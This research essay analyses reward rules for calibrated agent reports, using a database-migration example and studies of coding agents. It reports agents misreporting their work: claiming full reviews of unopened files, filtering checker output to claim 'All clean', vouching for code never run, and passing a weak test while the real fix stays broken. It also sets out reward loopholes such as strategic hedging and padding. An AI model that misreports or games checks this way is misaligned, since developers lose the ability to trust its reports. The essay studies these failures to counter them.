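They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first stage, the model wrote many answers to each open-ended request. A stronger model then merged the answers into one paragraph, stating each claim with a confidence that reflected how many answers contained it. Training on these paragraphs taught the small model to write sentences such as "I estimate with 75% confidence that …".

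The second stage was reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The model wrote a paragraph about the topic of a question without seeing the question. A simulated reader then listed the possible answers in the paragraph and assigned a probability to each. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer, which is another proper scoring rule.

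The same approach would work on an agent report. The simulated reader sees only the report, and the matcher asks it, "Did all 48 tables move?" These forecasts are invented, but they show how the scores would behave:

| The report's account of the migration | Reader's forecast for "yes" | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "The migration completed" | 95% | ln 0.05 = −3.00 |
| "The migration tool reported success" | 85% | ln 0.15 = −1.90 |
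| "I believe the migration completed" | 70% | ln 0.30 = −1.20 |
| No mention of it | 50% | ln 0.50 = −0.69 |
| "45 of 48 tables moved" | 1% | ln 0.99 = −0.01 |

This closes the loophole that attribution shields open in other matchers, because a literally true remark about the tool gets little reward if it misleads the reader. It also handles "should" without an entry for it. However, the developer has to choose the questions, and the reward doesn't cover anything they leave out.

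Band and colleagues compared their calibrated model with versions of Llama 2 7B trained only for factual accuracy. On trivia questions, both human and simulated readers of the calibrated model's paragraphs made forecasts with clearly lower ECE and accuracy that was as good or better. Simulated readers also did better on science and biomedical questions, which the model had not been trained on.

The model also wrote biographies, another task outside its training. Band and colleagues scored individual claims, and this time they gave the language model that assigned the probabilities a word table, a short list of phrases with values from a 1990 survey by Wallsten. Calibration and accuracy both improved. The researchers attribute the gain in accuracy to a larger share of claims that were correct but less precise. An agent could also raise its accuracy by being less precise, for example by writing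 "the migration ran" when the developer needs to know whether it completed.

### Adding calibration to a reward for correctness

Both the word tables and the simulated reader have to interpret language. Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced, avoids the problem by having the model state a number. The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and gives a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

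y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

The extra y is there for a reason. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model could score perfectly by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. With the added term, a model that honestly states its probability p can expect

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its real confidence in it. Damani and colleagues prove a version of this result for any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties.

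The logarithmic rule has no such bound, and the result fails for it. An honest model with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores better on average whenever the honest model's chance of being correct is below about 65%.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence.

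| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

On the other datasets, ordinary training made the model's calibration worse. Isha Puri, one of the lead authors, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* that models trained this way become "more capable and more overconfident at the same time". RLCR reversed the effect, but the average gap on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21. An agent trained on one kind of project will probably be less well calibrated on another.

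Telling a model to think about its uncertainty improved calibration much less than rewarding it did. When the model with ordinary training had to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

With the same readings as before, RLCR's reward would be 0.96 for the login statement and −0.49 for the migration statement. The method can't be applied to reports unchanged, because an agent writing a report chooses which claims to make instead of answering a set question.

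### Confidence in single claims

Damani and colleagues score one answer at a time, but a report contains many claims. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to the individual steps of a solution. It starts from behavioral calibration, which means that a model should answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold t set by the user. If a correct answer scores 1 and no answer scores 0, this policy is best when the penalty for an error is t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 90%, for example, the penalty is 9.

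They first put the threshold in the prompt and varied it during training. This failed because the model refused too often at low thresholds and barely responded to changes in the threshold. They then had the model state its confidence, rescaled the rewards to keep them bounded, and averaged the reward it would earn over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This gives the same formula as RLCR.

The derivation gives the Brier score a practical meaning because it treats the agent as writing for many readers with different tolerance for risk. A stated probability is useful both to a developer who is about to delete the old database and might want 99% confidence that the migration completed, and to one who is only planning the next day's work and might be content with 60%.

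To score individual claims, Wu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, divide its solutions to mathematics problems into steps and give a confidence for each. Only the correctness of the final answer was known during training, so they had to combine the confidences into one number. Multiplying them encouraged overconfidence. Ten steps at 80% give a product of 11%, which is suitably low for a wrong solution even though the model expressed high confidence in every step. Taking the minimum worked better, because the model could lower the combined number only by giving a particular step a low confidence.

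They then tested the models on 100 very hard problems, and GPT-5 judged the individual claims. "Separation" in this table is the probability that a correct claim has a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Correct claims | Separation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 55.8% | 0.617 | 0.456 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with the minimum | 53.7% | 0.788 | 0.258 |
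| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 0.719 | 0.130 |

The trained model was better at flagging its weak steps, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, had the lower calibration error. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower error to Gemini's accuracy. Nearly all of its claims were correct and it gave high confidence to nearly all of them, so it made few errors but gave readers little warning of them.

Agent reports are easier to score in one respect, because a matcher with access to the work record can often check each claim separately. The developer can then apply the Brier score to every claim without combining the confidences.

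### Numbers, words and the reader

An agent could make its report easier to score by stating a number, as in "I am 70% sure that the migration completed". Scorers would no longer have to agree on what probability "I believe" means, and could apply the Brier score to the number the agent gave.

It is less clear that readers would benefit. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* cites studies in which verbal hedges did more than numbers to help people judge a model's credibility and work accurately with it. Duan and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which how a model's uncertainty was worded affected how much people relied on its answers.

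People also respond to features of a text that have nothing to do with how confident the writer is. Steyvers and colleagues, as described by Petridis and colleagues, found that users overestimate the accuracy of models' answers and trust them more when the explanations are longer, even if the answers are no more accurate. If an agent wrote "I believe the migration completed" and then three sentences about how the tool works, the extra length might cancel the effect of the hedge.

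None of these experiments used agent reports, and even Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew and rely on the text. It is still unknown whether a developer who reads "70%" is more likely to check the database than one who reads "I believe". Until someone tests this, the agent can give both, as in "I believe the migration completed (about 70%)". The matcher would score the number and separately reject contradictory combinations, such as "I'm certain (60%)".

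### One report is too few

A perfectly calibrated agent receives a penalty of 0.49 for three in every ten claims that it makes with 70% confidence, so that penalty for the migration does not show that the agent was overconfident. Even in 100 such claims, chance alone will often move the share of true ones five points or more from 70%. A developer therefore needs roughly 100 claims to tell an agent that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time.

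Training does not need to settle the question for any single report, because honest probabilities get the best Brier score on average, but it does need tasks with different outcomes. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, so the least confident report always scores highest if the migration tool loses the same three tables each time, and the most confident one does if every migration completes. The agent learns a sensible level of confidence only from a mixture of both kinds of task. If 95% of the migrations in training complete, the agent will learn to be about 95% sure after an exit code of 0, and will be overconfident in a company where migrations often fail.

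### A probability where a query would do

The most serious problem is that an agent can be perfectly calibrated about something it should have looked up. Say it handles 100 migrations and reports 70% confidence that each is complete, without ever counting the tables. If 70 are complete, its Brier score includes no penalty for miscalibration, but the developer still has to check all 100 databases.

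Defenders can point out that the reward does favour checking. Under RLCR's formula, a claim honestly given 70% confidence scores 0.49 on average. After one query, the agent can write "all 48 tables moved" or "45 of 48 tables moved", whichever is true, and score 1. The query therefore raises the average reward by 0.51.

The gain is much smaller when the agent is already fairly sure. At 95% confidence it is only about 0.10, which a penalty for long runs or extra commands could easily outweigh. But one migration in twenty would still be incomplete, and the developer might be about to delete the only other copy of the data.

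The score also doesn't reflect whether the agent could have checked the claim. This matters because a developer can work out what to do next from "I had no access to the database" but not from "70%".

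## Reading a hedge as a statement about what was checked

A developer who reads "the login fix should now work" will probably conclude that the agent did not try to log in. On this reading, "should" describes how far the testing got, and the matcher doesn't need to turn the word into a probability. It asks whether the work record contains a check of the claim, what the check showed, and whether the agent saw the result before it wrote the report. The verdict depends on the answers and on the wording:

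| What the agent had seen | "The login fix works" | "The login fix should now work" |
|---|---|---|
| A check that passed | accurate | over-hedging |
| No check | overclaim, even if the fix works | accurate |
| A check that failed | overclaim | misleading |

This table does not depend on whether the core claim is true. In the example report, the agent edited the login code and never ran it, so "should now work" is accurate. "The login fix works" would have been an overclaim, even though the login worked when someone tried it later. Rewarding the agent for being right by luck would encourage the same wording next time, when the fix might fail.

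The agent that wrote "I believe the migration completed" had seen an exit code of 0 but had not looked at the tables. If an exit code doesn't count as a check of the tables, this statement is accurate too, even though three tables were missing. None of the earlier rules gives full marks to both hedged statements. The deletion rule fails the migration statement, the Brier score penalises both, and the skipping rule scores neither.

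### A warning about the three tables

Suppose the migration tool noticed the problem and produced the warning "3 tables skipped", but still exited with code 0. The verdict on "I believe the migration completed" then depends on where the warning went:

| Where the warning appeared | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | accurate |
| In the output that the agent read | misleading |
| In a log file that the agent never opened | accurate, though the agent missed an easy check |
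| In output that the agent cut to its last line | disputed |

The database is the same in all four cases. In the second, the agent had evidence that the migration was incomplete, but the developer cannot tell that from "I believe".

The last case resembles one that Yang and colleagues collected. An agent ran a code checker called Biome, filtered the output to lines containing "Checked", and reported "All clean." The only line left was a summary with 236 files checked and no fixes applied. A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages. If a matcher considers only what the agent saw, agents can improve their scores by filtering out unfavorable results. The matcher should therefore treat removed output as seen if it can recover it, and otherwise should at least not count the remaining output as a passed check.

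The matcher also needs a definition of "saw". *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* counts a line as read once a tool call has brought it into the model's context, which avoids guessing what the model noticed. Agents do overlook things in their context. When every line needed to identify a planted defect was in their context, they reported the defect 83.2% of the time. In one task, some agents restated a faulty step of a mathematical proof in its correct form and then certified that they had checked the proof line by line.

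An agent that overlooked the warning about the tables would still get the verdict "misleading". That is harsh if the oversight was innocent, but the developer is misled either way, and the log can't show what the agent noticed.

### When the check tested something else

A passed check supports an unhedged claim only if the check tested that claim. In the plugin case from Yang and colleagues, the agent had tested only against a mock client, so "should start normally" would be acceptable under the table. But Yang and colleagues classed the claim as unfaithful because the report also assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, which went further than inviting the user to try it. Their suggested rewrite leaves out "should". It gives the 19 milliseconds, mentions the mock client, and adds, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked."

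The mismatch can be harder to spot. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a task to fix an explicit "flush" command in Django, a web framework. The command should send waiting text to its destination immediately. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text, and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. One model made every write cause a flush but left the explicit command broken, and the test still passed. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit command, the patched code failed.

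In that case, "the official test passes" is accurate, but "explicit flushing now works" is false. A matcher that checks statements only against the log would accept both, because the log shows only a pass.

A test run can also stop before it checks the agent's change. In another Django task, an agent's edit broke a function that the test program needed to start. Both requested test suites stopped before running the selected tests, but the agent still reported a fix. Gao records such results as "unknown", not as failures, which puts them in the "no check" row. The agent's unhedged report of a fix is therefore an overclaim. A hedged report would also mislead if it left out the crash, because the developer needs to know that the tests no longer start.

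The timing of a check also matters. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents and compared the coding agents' final reports with the record. In four cases, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A matcher can catch this by comparing the time of the last relevant edit with the time of the last check. If the edit came later, the claim goes back to the "no check" row.

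Language models also make mistakes when they interpret test records. Gao gave two models the results of 16 checks and asked for a verdict, the facts behind it and a conclusion that stayed within what the check covered. All 122 verdicts they gave were correct, but only 95 of the 128 outputs also got the facts and the scope right. Sixteen outputs misreported facts, and 11 others claimed more than the check covered. A developer who tests a matcher only on its verdicts would miss these errors.

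### How often reports exceed the record

Yang and colleagues studied the problem in real conversations between developers and coding agents. They first collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. This gave 395 claims, and for 339 of them the records showed what had gone wrong. Some claims belong to more than one category:

| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
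|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | "Done", although the agent had pushed the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | 14 pending tasks reported when the folder held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | A possible cause of missing sound presented as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | A new version called "healthy" because of a health check on the old one |

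In the largest category, agents overstated how complete the work was in 110 claims. In 71, they promised behaviour under conditions the code didn't handle. In another 56, they treated a real edit, operation or limited check as proof of some further effect. The verdict table addresses these 56 most directly, because the evidence was real but the claims went beyond it. These counts describe errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so less noticeable errors may follow a different pattern.

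To find out how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample and annotated 435 reports. Of these, 162 (37.24%) had at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 had three or more. The conversations came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate in company projects could differ.

The annotators' standard was more lenient than a strict reading of the table. They marked a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it, or if they could identify a part of it that went beyond what the records established. They did not mark a claim as unfaithful just because the agent had run no test. For example, an agent that writes "I renamed the variable in all three files" after three successful edits has tested nothing, but the edits support the claim.

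*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* examines a case in which the check is feasible but tedious. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent must review between 100 and 519 files, write a short brief and explain how it covered the material. All the files fit within the context window of each proprietary model it tested, so length doesn't explain why those models skipped some. A program checks the log and counts a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appears nowhere else.

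Twelve models completed 1,140 runs, and in 774 of them (67.9%) the agent left at least one file unopened. A language-model judge sorted the reports from these incomplete runs into three groups:

| Verdict | What the report did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | disclosed that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |
| Omission | left the gap unmentioned, without claiming a full review | 213 | 27.5% |
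| Overclaim | falsely claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% |

The study classed 80.4% of incomplete runs as misleading, a category that covers both omissions and overclaims. The share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The designers deliberately made the tasks demanding, partly by testing them on Claude Opus, so these rates probably don't apply to everyday work.

The agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. One Claude Opus 5 agent reported that it had read 74 of 240 proofs line by line and described 113 unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you". A reader can then assign someone to the 113 proofs.

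Delegation made agents less open about gaps in their reviews. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring the agent to delegate parts of the review to subagents reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the misleading share of those incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. OverclaimBench counts whatever a subagent reads as read by the agent. A matcher could likewise count a subagent's checks as the agent's own, but the main agent may not know what its subagents skipped.

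Admissions of failure appear much more reliable than claims of success. Wang and colleagues examined 61 final reports from two of their three kinds of task. In 40 of them, the agent claimed the work was complete, and the record contradicted nine of those claims. In the other 21, the agent admitted partial completion or failure, and the record contradicted none of those admissions. If admissions were contradicted as often as claims of completion, zero out of 21 would occur only about once in 200 tries. That calculation treats the reports as independent, although a handful of models wrote them all. An admission also claims less, so there is less for the record to contradict.

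*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares the agent's last test run with its closing messages, and counts a claim of success only if the final message contains no hedge. This rule is reasonable for measuring confident errors. If the matcher used it to set a reward, it would ignore hedged reports and so remove the right-hand column of the verdict table, including the case in which an agent sees a test fail and writes "should now work". Agents saw such failures in at least 43 of the study's 300 unsuccessful attempts. In each of these, the agent's output named a test that also failed in the final grading, and the last mention of that test still reported a failure.

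### Verbs that blur the check

An agent can obscure what it checked without using a hedge. In one OverclaimBench run, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked the 240 lemma files" against the minutes of a review meeting, but it had opened 21 of the files. The judge called this an omission because "cross-checked" doesn't quite mean "read", although many readers would assume the agent had opened every file.

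GPT-5.6-terra gave a subtler example when it wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the report didn't mention that the agent had not opened 85 of them. A program can compile files without showing their contents to the agent.

The judge was also least consistent on words like these. It judged each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times. It gave the same verdict every time for 705 runs, and for 43 of the other 69 it switched between overclaim and omission. These switches hardly affect the 80.4% figure, since both verdicts count as misleading. A reward that penalised overclaims more than omissions would be less stable, because the matcher could score the same sentence differently each time.

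As a remedy, the matcher could translate the verb into actions that can be confirmed from the log, such as opening, searching or running a file, and then determine which of these a reader would expect. For a request to review 240 proofs, "cross-checked" suggests at least opening them, so the Gemini report should get the same penalty as a false claim to have opened them all.

### What "we believe" implies

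Courts have also had to decide what a hedge implies about the evidence behind it. Companies that offer shares to the American public must file a registration statement, and buyers can sue if it contains an untrue statement of fact or omits a fact needed to keep it from misleading readers. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, wrote in its registration statement that "we believe our contract arrangements" comply with the law. The federal government later accused Omnicare of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued.

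The appeals court let the case proceed on the ground that the stated belief was objectively false, which amounts to the deletion rule. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Justice Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who states that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, unaware that a competitor has just launched a better one. Her statement is untrue, but it would have been true if she had said "I believe" they have the highest resolution, because she would have been admitting that she might be wrong.

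Omnicare went further and argued that a sincere opinion cannot mislead by omission. According to ABA Journal's *Misleading corporate statements of opinion can be basis for investor suits*, Kagan granted that this had "more than a kernel of truth". But Courthouse News quotes her objection, which also applies to the skipping rule, that the argument "would nullify that statutory requirement" for every sentence that begins with "we believe".

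Under the Court's standard, a reasonable investor may take an opinion to imply something about how the company looked into the matter or what it knew. If the real facts are different and the company leaves them out, the opinion is misleading. But a company doesn't have to disclose every fact that points the other way, and investors must read the opinion together with the text around it. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Omnicare's statements had misled anyone.

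Applied to the migration, this standard gives mostly the same verdicts as the table:

| What the agent wrote or knew | Verdict under the *Omnicare* standard |
|---|---|
| "I believe the migration completed", after an exit code of 0 | probably acceptable |
| The same words, after reading "3 tables skipped" | misleading by omission |
| The same words, after a warning about an outdated setting | acceptable, since the warning hardly bears on the claim |
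| The same words, without having run the command | misleading, since a reader would assume some basis |
| "I believe it completed, because all 48 tables are there" | false, because of the fact after "because" |

The fourth row shows a gap in the verdict table, which accepts any hedge when nothing was checked. An agent that writes "I believe" implies that it had some evidence, though inconclusive. The matcher should therefore require a minimum basis for a hedge. For the login, reading the code and editing it would be enough.

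The Court and the table differ more on flat claims. In law, the chief executive's flat statement is untrue because a better television exists, however careful she was. If no better one existed, her statement would not be untrue, even if she had guessed. In the table, the score for a flat claim depends on its support. This makes more sense in training, where the aim is to teach the agent when to make a flat claim, and an agent can learn little from an outcome it had no way of knowing.

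### Matching the hedge to the model's confidence

Another approach compares the hedge with the agent's own confidence, regardless of what it checked. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) estimate that confidence from repeated answers to the same question. They score an answer as more faithful when the average gap between this confidence and the decisiveness of its wording is smaller. Models did poorly on this measure, often answering decisively when their repeated answers disagreed.

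*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* found that the link between GPT-5's hedges and its internal confidence can change with the kind of question. A developer would therefore have to measure the gap again on agent reports.

The approach has a deeper problem when the work record can settle the question. Suppose a developer has the agent write its report ten times from the same log, and nine versions state that the migration completed. Its confidence is then 0.9. If a flat claim has a decisiveness of 1 and "I believe" has 0.7, the gaps are:

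- 0.1 for "the migration completed"
- 0.2 for "I believe the migration completed"

The unhedged claim scores better, even though the agent never looked at the tables. Scoring this way would reward an agent for sounding sure when it trusts exit codes too much.

The measure is more useful when no check is available. If a test fails at random and the agent can only suspect why, a reader can't tell from the record how strongly the agent should word its suspicion. Comparing the wording with the agent's confidence would at least reveal whether the agent had presented a guess as a diagnosis.

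### Ordinary inference also counts as support

People often infer things without checking them. A developer who saves a file doesn't usually list the folder to confirm the file exists. If the matcher required an explicit check for every claim, it would penalise many sensible statements.

FaithDetector made this kind of error when it raised a false alarm over package-lock.json, a file that an installation command had generated. Yang and colleagues' annotators accepted the inference, and so did the simpler detector they used for comparison, which ran on the same model with a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector still did better overall, catching 87% of unfaithful claims, compared with the simpler detector's 59.7%.

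For the migration, the verdicts on both wordings depend on how the matcher treats the exit code:

| Does the exit code count as a passed check? | "The migration completed" | "I believe the migration completed" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | accurate | over-hedging |
| No | overclaim | accurate |

The matcher accepts exactly one of the two sentences in each case, and an agent could reasonably have written either.

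Under the standard in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), an exit code of 0 would not be a sufficient check. The paper's instructions for an AI reviewer require it to run the finished work as a user would and to rely only on the output it observes. They warn against "a weaker check a wrong answer could also pass", and an exit code of 0 when three tables are missing fits that description. This strictness suits a reviewer deciding whether to accept the work, but if a matcher applied it to every sentence of a report, agents would have to list a folder after each file they created.

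A more practical test is how closely the claim follows from what the command normally does. Creating package-lock.json is a direct effect of the installation. "The migration completed", however, covers 48 tables, and some migration tools skip a table and continue. If the tool is documented to return an error whenever a table fails to move, the exit code supports the unhedged claim. Otherwise it supports only the hedged one.

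The matcher often can't determine which kind of tool is involved. It could then use a middle category for inferred claims and accept both wordings, as long as the agent had seen no contrary evidence. Scoring would be less precise, but the matcher would no longer penalise the agent over a distinction it can't draw. For an irreversible step, such as deleting the old database, the developer could still require a direct check.

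### Hedges written out of habit

This reading assumes that the developer can infer something about testing from the word "should". Many people write "that should do it" after any repair, tested or not. Language models learned to write from people, so an agent may add the hedge out of habit, in which case it carries no information about what the agent checked.

How much a hedge reveals depends on how often the agent uses it in each situation. Suppose that an agent tests half of its fixes and writes "should" in 90% of its reports on untested ones:

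| Share of tested fixes reported with "should" | Chance that a fix reported with "should" is untested |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 80% | 53% |

In the last row, the word raises the chance that the fix is untested only from 50% to 53%. A developer can measure these rates for a particular agent by comparing the hedges in its old reports with the test logs. Until then, it would be a mistake to treat every "should" as a disclosure that the fix is untested.

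Training could make this reading accurate. If the matcher penalises "should" after a passed test and accepts it when no test was run, the agent will learn to use the word only for untested work. Readers would still have to learn the convention, and someone who uses several agents could easily apply it to an agent that was never trained on it.

Some hedges are also appropriate after a passed test. Suppose the agent tested the login on its own copy of the system and wrote, "The login should now work in production." This hedge is appropriate because production may have different settings. It would count as over-hedging in the table, though, if the matcher treated the local test as a check of the claim. The matcher therefore has to compare where the test ran with where the claim applies. "The login works locally; I have not tried it in production" makes that comparison easy, and the developer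 doesn't have to guess what "should" means.

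## How each scoring rule changes the way an agent writes

Training applies a scoring rule to thousands of reports, and small differences in reward determine which wording becomes common. Suppose an agent has run the migration command, seen an exit code of 0, and estimates a 0.6 chance that all 48 tables moved. It can state flatly that the migration completed, hedge the statement, leave it out, or count the tables first. Counting lowers the reward by c, because the developer may penalize long runs.

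If a true flat claim earns 1 and a false one loses 3, the flat claim earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. After counting the tables, the agent can write a true flat statement whatever the count was, so checking earns 1 − c. The value of a hedge depends on the rule:

| Rule for hedged statements | Flat claim | Hedged claim | Silence | Checking is best if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: score the core claim | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |
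| Skipping: leave the statement out | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half weight: 0.5 if true, −0.5 if false | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Probability: RLCR's formula | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Evidence: full marks for an honest "untested" | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

RLCR's formula uses its own scale, so a false claim made with certainty loses 1 instead of 3. In the evidence row, the flat claim loses 3 even if it is true, because the agent had not checked it.

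Under the deletion rule, an agent that doesn't check its claims scores best by saying nothing. Under the skipping rule, a hedged claim always scores 0 and a flat claim scores 4p − 3 on average, where p is the chance that it is true. Hedging therefore scores higher whenever p is below 0.75. The agent would write "I believe" whether a claim had a 70% or a 10% chance of being true, and the reader could not tell which.

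The last column shows a conflict between rewarding honest doubt and encouraging checks. Running a check reduces the agent's reward by c, and the more marks a rule gives for doubt, the smaller c must be for the check to be worthwhile. If "untested" earns full marks, even a check with a very small c lowers the agent's total reward. The developer can fix this by giving "untested" a lower mark, u, when the agent could have run a check. Checking then raises the total reward if a settled claim earns more than c extra, or 1 − u > c. With u = 0.7, the agent would run any check with c below 0.3. "Untested" can still earn full marks when the agent had no access to the database.

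The developer could also score silence below 0, for example by deducting 1 when the agent leaves out a result that the user asked for. Under the deletion rule, a flat claim then has a higher expected score than silence when 4p − 3 > −1, so the agent guesses whenever it is more than 50% confident. Under the skipping rule, a hedged sentence could avoid both penalties, because it mentions the migration and still can't be marked wrong.

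### Averages favour a short list of safe claims

Many rewards use the share of a report's claims that are true, which gives hedging another advantage. If an agent makes three claims that are certain to be true and a fourth with a 0.6 chance of being true, its expected score is 0.9. If it hedges the fourth claim and the matcher skips it, the expected score rises to 1.0.

There is no fixed break-even point here. A flat claim raises the average only if it is more likely to be true than the agent's other claims are on average, so a more accurate agent has to hedge more. Take four claims with chances of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6:

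| Claims stated flatly | Expected share true | Expected F / (T + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| all four | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| the best three | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| the best two | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| the best one | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The plain average is highest when the agent makes a single firm claim. The last column uses the central term from Chen and colleagues, F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total. The added 1 discourages very short lists. After n claims that are certain to be true, adding another raises this score if its chance of being true is above n/(n + 1). This threshold is 0.75 after three claims and 0.95 after 19, so the agent has more reason to hedge in a long report.

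Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with several versions of their reward to see how it would behave. The results are averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
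| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding precision alone did not reduce the number of supported claims in this comparison, but it made the answers less useful. Adding a reward for detail raised the accuracy and detail scores further, while the win rate fell further. The model had padded its answers with general truths that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

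An agent could do the same by explaining what database migrations are for, or by listing every file it opened, and the matcher would confirm each sentence. Rewarding relevance prevented most of this, although a heavier weight on detail brought the win rate back down to 45.7%. Automatic graders produced all these figures, and Chen and colleagues had no human ratings to compare them with.

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, found more caution when they trained an agent for customer support. The agent looks up records and rules, then answers in text, asks for clarification or passes the customer to a person. The researchers compared rewards for precision, meaning the share of its claims that its retrieved records supported, with rewards for coverage of what human operators had told the customer. They tested each version on 500 conversations:

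| Reward | Text answers with hallucinations | Replies that met the customer's need | Replies with a text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Both, combined as F1 | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |

The coverage figures here count only operator claims that the researchers could verify from the agent's own sources. The agent trained on precision hallucinated least, but it was slightly more cautious than the agent trained on both precision and coverage, answering 18 fewer customers in text and meeting fewer customers' needs. The agent trained on coverage alone erred in the other direction, adding unsupported claims because nothing in its reward penalised them.

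Stoianov and colleagues then gave precision more influence. The core of their final reward is

p × (0.3 + 0.7c),

where p is precision and c is coverage, adjusted for whether the reply met the customer's need. A well-supported answer earns something even if it covers none of the operator's points, whereas F1 would give it zero. With the rest of the reward unchanged, this reduced hallucinations from 17.2% to 12.3% and text answers by only 1.6 points. Replies without any factual claims earn reduced credit, so the agent gains little from being vague.

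To improve the agent further, support assessors reviewed 674 answers, and the researchers turned recurring mistakes into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the agent had left out when a bonus would be paid. Replacing a general rule score with ten of these checks and a penalty for missing the customer's need raised text answers from 78.2% to 89.3% and cut hallucinations to 8.1%. A developer could write similar checks for agent reports, such as whether the report mentions failed tests in the module the user asked about.

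### Penalising the hedge itself

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a reward that penalises hedging directly. The model writes image captions, so the image takes the place of the work record. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, lists the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption and checks each one against the image. It is instructed to treat "possibly A" and "A or B" as errors when the image clearly shows A, but to accept them when the image is unclear. Hedging about something the image clearly shows closely resembles over-hedging in an agent's report.

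A program then counts hedging phrases and multiplies the reward by

exp(−0.1 × excess hedges),

where one hedge per 90 words is free. A caption of 270 words with eight hedges has five too many and keeps 61% of its reward. The researchers chose the value 0.1 without tuning it.

They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 10,000 images, with eight captions per image, and tested this penalty separately. Hedging phrases fell from 1.75 per 100 words without the penalty to 0.89 with it. Accuracy changed little. On 160 test images, the model trained with the penalty made 1.52 false claims and missed 0.80 facts per caption. In the paper's comparison of severity weights, which left the penalty out, the model trained with the same weights made 1.60 false claims and missed 0.76 facts.

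The measurement used the same list of phrases as the penalty, so a model that had switched to hedges outside the list would look equally improved. The paper acknowledges this risk. The experiment also can't show what the judge's instruction achieves by itself, since nobody trained a model without it.

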